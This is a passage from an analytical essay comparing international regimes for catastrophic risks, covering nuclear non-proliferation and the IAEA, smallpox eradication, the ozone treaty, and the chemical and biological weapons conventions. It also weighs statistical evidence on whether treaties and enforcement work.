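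Abolishing the veto would also have had less effect than Baruch suggested. A majority vote to punish a small country such as Belgium might have meant sanctions, but a vote to punish the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war unless the offender backed down, because the Authority would have had no force able to defeat either of them.

### How the forecasts turned out

Barnard and colleagues wrote that if nations or their citizens carried on intrinsically dangerous activities, the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless". Baruch told his audience that they must choose between world peace and world destruction. Neither set a date, so neither can yet be proved wrong, but others were more specific.

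| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build bombs within five years | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 |
| 1951 | Bertrand Russell expected human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable | None of the three |
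| 1960 | C. P. Snow, a novelist and physicist, expected some bombs to go off within ten years if enough countries made them | No nuclear attack or accidental nuclear explosion |
| 1963 | President Kennedy feared 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel and India |

The experts underestimated how quickly a determined rival could catch up, and they were too pessimistic about what would follow. Russell's forecast was the most clearly wrong. He thought a world of separate nuclear powers could not last for 50 years, and it has now lasted for more than 75. Kennedy's forecast is harder to judge, because he said it would come true "unless we are successful", and his warning was part of the push for the treaties that may have prevented what he predicted.

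### What governments built instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted checks on how they used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It promotes nuclear power and runs "safeguards", measurements and inspections meant to show whether a country has diverted material to weapons. Rydell points out in *Going for Baruch* that this was exactly the arrangement the experts of 1946 had warned would not work.

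The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons for now but must pursue disarmament. The rest promise not to acquire any and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

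A state under full safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. They measure material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough to make one bomb after allowing for losses. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month if the material is ready to use, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium.

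Those goals leave gaps that the experts of 1946 would have recognised. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, well within the month allowed for detection. The plutonium in large plants is also hard to measure precisely. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

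The IAEA does this work cheaply. In the mid-2020s its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, with more than a third going to verification. It had roughly 300 inspectors for about 1,300 sites, while the experts of 1946 wanted that many for a single diffusion plant. The budget comes to about five euro cents for each person on Earth, compared with the $140 Bostrom imagined for his surveillance system.

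On the six dimensions of power, the two designs compare as follows.

| Dimension | Atomic Development Authority, with Baruch's changes | IAEA and NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All dangerous nuclear work, and licences for the rest | Civilian nuclear material, with no control over existing arsenals |
| Intrusiveness | Runs the mines and plants itself | Checks declared sites, with wider access where states have agreed to it |
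| Reach | Every country, including the great powers | 191 parties, five of which may keep weapons |
| Power to override | Punishment without a veto | A majority of the IAEA's board can declare a breach, but any of the five can veto UN sanctions |
| Speed | Immediate punishment intended | Detection goals of a month to a year, and often years before sanctions |
| Reversibility | Low on paper, though a state could seize plants on its soil | High, since a party may leave the NPT at three months' notice |

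The IAEA has less power than the Authority would have had on five of the dimensions, and its members can take that power back more easily. If the IAEA was enough, the Authority was not needed.

### Four countries that tested the system

Iraq showed that inspectors could miss a large nuclear programme. It was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly checked the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors to whom the Security Council had given much stronger powers found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. It is voluntary, although about 140 states have brought it into force. In 2003 inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived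 its nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway, which shows that better detection does not help if militarily powerful states disregard the findings.

Inspectors did well in North Korea, where their first samples, in 1992, suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, then accepted a freeze on plutonium production in 1994. After that deal collapsed, it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had 14 years of warning but no means of enforcement that any of them was willing to use, because North Korea could shell Seoul and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. An authority without a veto would have faced the same threat to Seoul.

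Libya bought centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Western intelligence agencies, not the IAEA, discovered the purchases. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 after years of sanctions, months of secret talks and the seizure of a shipload of parts. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which gave other governments a reason to doubt that disarming would keep them safe.

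Rydell notes that Khan got his know-how from URENCO, a multinational enrichment company in the Netherlands. This is a problem for the 1946 plan, because the Authority would have trained people from many countries to run its plants, and some of them could have taken the skills home.

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has gone unsettled for more than twenty years. An exile group revealed two undeclared sites in 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in late 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection. The IAEA repeatedly found that it was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually broke the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities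 if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed machinery, but Iran then cut back its cooperation and the inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned in September.

The argument over Iran carried over into the NPT's four-week review, which ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third review in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's programme that the United States apparently insisted on including. In the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, calls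 a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, is nearly as worried, arguing that governments still praise the treaty but do too little to carry it out.

A failed conference does not change anyone's legal duties, and the NPT survived failures in 2015 and 2022. But it has no enforcer of its own, so it depends more than most law on governments continuing to expect others to comply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and the two countries inspected each other without a central body until inspections stopped in 2020.

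### Why did so few countries build the bomb?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Safeguards alone cannot explain this, since they did not stop any of the four programmes above. But they made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, because a government had to either build a second, hidden industry or openly break with the inspectors. They also gave neighbours some evidence that a country was not arming, which removes one of the main reasons to start a programme. That benefit is hard to measure because the programmes it prevented never began.

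The scarcity of bomb material probably mattered more, and suppliers can refuse to sell the equipment for making it. That barrier can fail, as it did when India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The material is hard for others to get largely because its owners guard it, not because little of it exists. Rydell cites an estimate that by 2004 the world had enough for well over 100,000 Hiroshima-sized bombs. The IAEA had confirmed 18 cases of trafficking in plutonium or highly enriched uranium since 1993, a few of them involving kilograms.

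Many countries that could make the material for nuclear weapons have chosen not to build them. Japan and West Germany had the industry but relied on American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s, and both depended on it too heavily to refuse. The Soviet Union had similar power over its allies in Eastern Europe. Most of the countries that built nuclear weapons after 1970 had dangerous enemies and no protector they fully trusted. Alliances do not explain every case, since Sweden was neutral and also gave up its programme.

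The pressure on allies complicates the comparison with 1946 because it was centralised power, even though no treaty created it. The countries under pressure had no vote in how Washington or Moscow used it. Anyone who looks only at the IAEA will therefore underestimate how much power it took to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. The pressure worked on South Korea but not on China, and it may weaken if allies stop believing that the United States would defend them.

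The experts were right that inspection alone would not stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but wrong that a world authority had to own the mines and plants. Weak inspection, control of a scarce material and pressure from two superpowers kept the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy feared. This arrangement was sufficient only for somebody who could tolerate about ten nuclear states, and it may not stay sufficient even for them if American guarantees weaken or more countries follow North Korea out of the treaty.

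### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

The IAEA deserves almost no credit for this. It has no power over existing arsenals, which grew to tens of thousands of weapons while it inspected civilian reactors elsewhere.

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, and it fits the fact that the two superpowers never fought each other directly on a large scale. But the United States also did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, where its opponents on the battlefield had none. Fear of Soviet intervention and a growing sense that using the bomb was unacceptable may both have contributed. Deterrence is weakest against mistakes, because a leader who wrongly believes that an attack has begun may think there is nothing left to deter.

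On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow and did not know the charges were signals. According to a crew member's later account, the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him down. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

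On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov may not have prevented a war by himself, since his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion when their radar showed nothing. But no treaty or international body was responsible for the safe outcome of this incident or the one involving Arkhipov, who could easily have been on a different submarine.

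If the plan of 1946 had worked, there would have been no nuclear torpedo on B-59 and no missiles for Petrov's satellites to watch for. A government that wanted to launch a nuclear attack would first have had to seize a plant and build bombs, giving everyone else months instead of minutes to react. This is the best argument for the Authority, and it holds even though the number of nuclear states was later successfully limited. The plan had its own dangers, since in a crisis each side might have rushed to seize the plants on its territory before its rivals seized theirs, but these dangers would have developed much more slowly than a false alarm.

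The record therefore supports a weaker conclusion about the use of nuclear weapons than about their spread. It refutes the view that nuclear war was certain by 2000 without a world government, but it doesn't show that the risk was ever tolerably low. 81 years are far too few to reveal a yearly risk of, say, 1 in 10,000, and in at least some of those years avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgement of whoever was on duty.

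## What do smallpox, ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons show?

Nuclear weapons are only one danger, and two superpowers shaped much of their history. Four other international efforts allow a wider comparison: the eradication of smallpox, the protection of the ozone layer, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Their central bodies range from an inspectorate with hundreds of staff to an office of three people, but the one with the most inspectors did not get the best results.

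### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox still infected 10–15 million people in 31 countries and territories. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, began an intensified campaign against it that January. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of the smallpox campaign, the organisation "could not compel a Member State" to do what it had promised. The World Health Assembly, which represents all the members, unanimously approved eradication in 1959 but provided no special funds. Until the end of 1966 the WHO never had more than about six medical officers working on it. The Assembly then set aside $2.4 million a year, and the smallpox staff grew to 50 in 1967 and later to more than 100. The staff offered advice, vaccine and money, and if a health ministry did nothing, they sometimes went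 to the head of state. Tens of thousands of national health workers did most of the work.

International aid totalled about $98 million from 1967 to 1979, including $34 million from the WHO's regular budget, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the history. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, estimates that the affected countries spent a further $200 million, so the WHO's regular budget covered about 11 per cent of the total. The institute adds that every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox.

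Governments were slow to pay, even with benefits that large. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, Donald Henderson, who ran the WHO's smallpox unit, wrote that he could not fund the programme there beyond April or May. His unit also could not move money freely between the WHO's regional offices. A body with the power to tax would have avoided this problem, though the campaign succeeded without one.

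Ring vaccination also reduced the campaign's need for compulsion. Health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. Suppose each patient would infect five others on average if nobody were immune. Mass vaccination must then protect over 80 per cent of the population to bring that number below one. Ring vaccination must also prevent over four in five infections, but only around known patients. In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries got rid of smallpox within two years.

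Smallpox was unusually well suited to this approach. It caused an obvious rash, people without symptoms did not pass it on, and no animal carried it. The vaccine gave long protection and withstood heat. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this combination unique among human infections and warns against treating the campaign as a template for others.

Although the WHO lacked formal power, officials in South Asia sometimes vaccinated people against their will. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, finds that this was the exception, and that WHO staff could not do it without help from national politicians, police and soldiers. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* gives an example from the historian Paul Greenough, in which health officials arrived with police at a tribal person's home in Bihar, India, in 1975. Some American doctors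 who worked for the WHO also intimidated local health officials, but they worked there only because national governments let them. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* describes how India generally stopped WHO employees from running operations in its eastern border districts.

The smallpox campaign therefore used more centralised power than the WHO had, much as the effort to limit nuclear weapons used the superpowers' influence over their allies. National governments supplied the force, and no world authority had to override them.

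After eradication, the main danger came from laboratories. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox in an outbreak linked to a laboratory in the building where she worked. Arita and Breman (1979), in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, counted at least 12 laboratories that still held the virus. By April 1979 only eight did, in seven countries, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history. By the end of 1983 all known stocks were in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. The other governments gave up their stocks voluntarily. This was fairly easy because most of them had little use for the virus and the Birmingham outbreak had frightened them.

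Nobody could be sure that countries had given up all their smallpox virus. The campaign group Third World Network points out that WHO records do not show which countries destroyed their virus and which transferred it. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom at a US government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Two official stocks also remain, although the WHO records that its members decided in 1996 to destroy them by June 1999.

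### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from small exemptions. Every UN member has joined the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

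The treaty has no inspectors, and governments report their own production. Members may not trade CFCs with outsiders, which helps make the agreement self-enforcing. This trade ban seems to have influenced South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, which joined in 1992. Rich countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had spent roughly $4 billion by the early 2020s. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its board.

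If a country breaks the rules, a committee of ten members usually offers help first. The full membership can then issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade. Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, so the other members restricted its CFC exports and foreign donors paid it to close its CFC factories. The factories stopped production at the end of 2000.

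The Montreal Protocol also contains a rare power to override governments. Members can tighten limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them. This power applies only to chemicals the treaty already covers, and in practice members decide by consensus.

Most governments had good reasons to comply anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits at over $1 trillion even if no other country acted, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes.

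The treaty's hardest known test involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily, even with old foam and equipment still leaking some. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, and that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

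The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source by comparing pollution measured at one station in South Korea and one in Japan with models of the wind that had carried it there. Eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest, partly because there were too few stations elsewhere.

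China increased its inspections and closed illegal plants, although the amounts its officials reported finding were far too small to explain the emissions. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the breach, and emissions from eastern China also dropped sharply.

This is good evidence that outside measurement can replace inspectors when cheating leaves a trace that spreads around the world. The treaty still depended on the Chinese government to act, and China had much less to gain from illegal foam than to lose in reputation. The method was also slow, exposing the breach roughly six years after it began. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, which takes decades to recover, but it would be far too long for a pathogen.

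### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It prohibits making, holding or using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first published in 2019, puts the OPCW's staff at about 500 and its budget at around €70 million a year.

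OPCW inspectors check declared stocks, watch their destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop it. On paper this is one of the most intrusive powers any international body holds over states, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection. Perhaps each worries about provoking one in return, or accusing a rival and finding nothing.

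Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of the total, and both wanted to get rid of it. In 1990, before the convention existed, they had agreed to destroy most of their stocks, which were ageing and of doubtful use against troops with protective equipment. The inspectors were useful because they gave each country evidence that the other was disarming, but they did not have to force either country to disarm.

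Syria was a test of what inspectors could do against a government that wanted to keep its chemical weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then made a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the convention. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war, a remarkable result that owed a great deal to the threat of force.

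Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. Investigators later blamed its forces for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and for several chlorine attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Chlorine was especially hard to control because water treatment plants and many industries need it. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that had been assigning blame. The next year OPCW members gave the organisation that task by majority vote, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step removed the remaining weapons. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

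Small secret stocks can also escape inspection in a country that has destroyed large ones. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons, attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and nearly 190 countries have joined. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate and no system of verification. Rhodes and Kemp counted three people in its support unit, which had a budget of about $1.4 million a year. The OPCW had more than 160 times as many staff. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022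 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three custodians, along with the United States and Britain, yet it broke the rules. Soon after signing in 1972, it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. At its height the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia later let American and British experts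 visit some civilian sites but kept its military sites closed.

Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who defected, said that the programme had also prepared smallpox as a weapon. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox at the World Health Assembly in 1958, and it kept one of the last two official stocks. If Alibek was right, the Soviet government helped eliminate the disease while preparing to spread it, and eradication would have made the weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating.

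It is uncertain whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. Someone can grow a biological arsenal from a single vial, often with the same equipment that makes vaccines, whereas a chemical arsenal is measured in tonnes. But a programme with tens of thousands of employees is hard to hide from inspectors who can enter its buildings. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors with strong powers found that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. That discrepancy helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Verification might therefore expose large state programmes but miss small ones.

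Governments negotiated over a verification system during the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A working group took up the subject again in 2023. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report, at least informally, by the end of August 2026. But each agreed passage depends on agreement about the whole, and the group works by consensus, so one country can block the entire report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification.

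Even complete agreement on the draft would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up a further group to discuss verification, a body to review new science and another to help countries use biology peacefully. It would also enlarge the support unit, although negotiators left the number of new staff blank in February (CBW Events, 2026). Delegates still disagree about exports. Some countries want easier access to materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that only five negotiating days remain. They run from 7 to 11 December, and the group reports to a review conference in 2027.

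### Does authority explain the outcomes?

| Regime | Central authority | Chokepoint | Ease of detection | Incentive to cheat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Weak: advice, money and persuasion | None for the disease; a few laboratories afterwards | Easy for patients, hard for hidden vials | Low for most states | Disease eradicated; known stocks in two laboratories |
| Ozone | Moderate but narrow: trade bans and binding majority votes, no inspectors | A few large CFC producers | Easy to detect in the air, slower to trace | Low for most states, higher for some companies | CFCs almost gone; one large breach found and largely ended |
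| Chemical weapons | Strongest: inspectors with wide access on paper | Some ingredients, but not chlorine | Easy for large stocks, hard for small ones | Low for most armies, high for Syria in a civil war | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria kept and used some |
| Biological weapons | Weakest: no inspectors | Few | Hard | High for the Soviet Union, unclear for others | A huge secret programme; no known catastrophe |

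In these cases, success depended more on how easily others could detect cheating and how much a cheat could gain than on the central body's power. The WHO's eradication of smallpox was the most complete success of the four, and the WHO had almost no power over governments. The OPCW had far more power but could not fully disarm Syria. This suggests that a regime can work with modest authority if violations are visible and most governments want the same result.

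Two other campaigns against disease support this explanation, because the central authority was similar but the diseases were very different from smallpox. The WHO tried to eradicate malaria from 1955 to 1969 and failed. Mosquitoes carry malaria, and many infected people have no symptoms. The WHO and its partners began a campaign against polio in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but the virus still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Most people infected with polio never show symptoms, so health workers cannot find every outbreak by looking for patients.

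But four cases cannot prove the pattern, particularly when smallpox and ozone were chosen because they are famous successes. Agreements that failed quietly, or prevented a problem so early that nobody noticed, might show something else. Coincidental matches are also likely in so small a sample. Suppose each case is simply a success or a failure, and an irrelevant yes-or-no factor is equally likely to be present or absent in each. The factor has a one-in-eight chance of matching all four outcomes, either directly or in reverse. Somebody who tries five such factors has about a 49 per cent chance of finding a perfect match.

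Governments probably gave inspectors to the OPCW because large chemical stocks are easy to count, and refused them for biological weapons partly because inspection looked less useful. If so, the difference between the two bans is due as much to the weapons as to the institutions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an OPCW for biology would work as well as the original, or that it would be useless.

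The lack of a biological catastrophe since 1975 does not show that the weak convention is sufficient. CBW Events argues that the convention has done much to keep biological weapons from spreading. That is plausible, since the convention made these weapons harder to defend politically and gave governments a reason to pass their own laws against them. But the United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, mostly because it saw little military use for such weapons, and groups like Aum Shinrikyo lacked the skill to make them work. The Soviet Union broke the convention for much of its history by running the largest known programme, and safety from those weapons depended on Soviet leaders choosing not to use them.

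Fifty-one years is also too short a record to show that the risk is low enough. If the chance of a biological catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 51 years would still be 60 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 95 per cent. The record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower figure, and even that figure is ten times the yearly risk that a limit of 1 per cent per century would allow. Biology is also becoming easier, so half a century without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about the next fifty years than about the last.

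## Across many treaties and emergencies, does stronger authority work better?

A pattern in four hand-picked cases could easily be coincidence. Other researchers have compared dozens of treaties, or more than a hundred governments, to see what correlates with success. Their results give some support to stronger enforcement, but the evidence is thinnest for the kinds of treaty that matter most for preventing catastrophe.

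### What 53 treaties achieved

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) draws on a search of 24,096 records, which found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. They supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and a few may have done harm. For example, the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and expect few consequences for breaking the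 treaties.

The team then excluded trade and finance treaties and tested four features of the rest. Rules on sharing information, monitoring members and hearing complaints made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

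This apparently good evidence for stronger authority depends on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports enforcement mechanisms in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore comes from the two environmental treaties, and anything else that sets them apart from the other 31 could explain their success. None of the security treaties had enforcement, so the comparison can't show whether it would help with weapons.

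Enforcement was also fairly mild. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, describes it as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. That is much weaker than Baruch's plan to punish great powers without letting them veto the punishment. Poirier adds that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement. This fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements, because a country that breaks a trade deal may lose access to its partners' markets even if no court intervenes.

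To compare outcomes as different as torture and tariffs, the team converted each estimate to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The results therefore don't show how much good a treaty did, and a large benefit that is hard to measure can look like a failure. For example, a treaty that cuts a harm by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, scores 4, which is highly significant, while one that cuts it by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20, scores 1.5, which is not significant.

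Requiring governments to report on themselves is very different from measuring a pollutant that anybody with the right instruments can detect. This difference may explain why the finding on information-sharing seems to contradict experience with the ozone treaty, where air measurements exposed illegal production.

Poirier says that treaties with fewer than about five countries also seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds, perhaps because the members were already like-minded. This is discouraging when a danger could start in any country, because a treaty among five like-minded governments would leave out the ones most likely to cause it.

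### Would the members have behaved well anyway?

Countries that already intend to follow a treaty's rules are the most likely to join it, so comparing members with non-members can overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose 80 of 100 members obey a rule, compared with 40 of 100 non-members. If 75 of the members would have obeyed without the treaty, it raised their compliance by 5 percentage points, not 40.

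Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of topics such as torture and literacy, and added a variable for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, GATT. Membership should have had little or nothing to do with the outcomes, so at the usual 10 per cent threshold, about 10 per cent of the analyses should have shown an effect by chance. Roughly 34 per cent did. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species produced similar results, and in one analysis it seemed to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent. The usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem and sometimes created new false results.

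This weakens the evidence even for trade treaties. Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, reducing child labour and easing migration. Trade could plausibly do both, but Chaudoin and colleagues found that GATT and WTO membership also appears to reduce torture, so a correlation with child labour is not very convincing evidence of a real effect.

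Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can attract countries that were already willing to comply and still constrain them after they join. Selection therefore doesn't prove that treaties are useless, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference between members and non-members comes from selection and how much from the treaty.

The same problem affects enforcement. Governments may accept penalties only when they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or they may insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make it look less effective. Two treaties are too few to tell which happened.

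The timing of the effects is also hard to interpret. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of treaties coming into force found none. He thinks treaties work mainly through the social pressure of negotiating and signing them, which would mean that making them legally binding adds little. But a government may also sign just after deciding to change its policy, in which case the treaty didn't cause the early effect.

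### Comparing a regime with its absence

Any judgement of a treaty depends on what would have happened without it. The Oslo–Potsdam measure, which Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend against its critics, makes that explicit:

effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best result − result without the regime)

A regime scores 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it achieves the best result for its members as a group. Suppose countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant without a treaty, emit 70 with it, and would ideally emit 40. The score is (70 − 100) ÷ (40 − 100), or 0.5, so the treaty achieved half of the possible improvement.

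Only the 70 is a measurement. The table shows how the score changes with the guess about emissions without the treaty.

| Assumed emissions without the treaty | Score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.50 |

The same treaty could be a success, a waste of time or a mistake. The ideal is also uncertain, and if it were 20 instead of 40, the original score would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

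Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, estimate what rational governments would have done alone and together. They found that a 1985 European treaty cut sulphur emissions more than governments would have done on their own. But most economists who have studied environmental agreements think countries largely agree to do what they would have done anyway in their own interest.

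Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, objects that the measure doesn't deal adequately with time. Suppose a treaty cuts emissions to 40 within ten years, when they would otherwise have been 70 and the ideal is 30. The treaty scores 0.75. If emissions would have reached 40 by year 20 without the treaty, it scores 0 in year 20, even though it prevented a decade of extra pollution.

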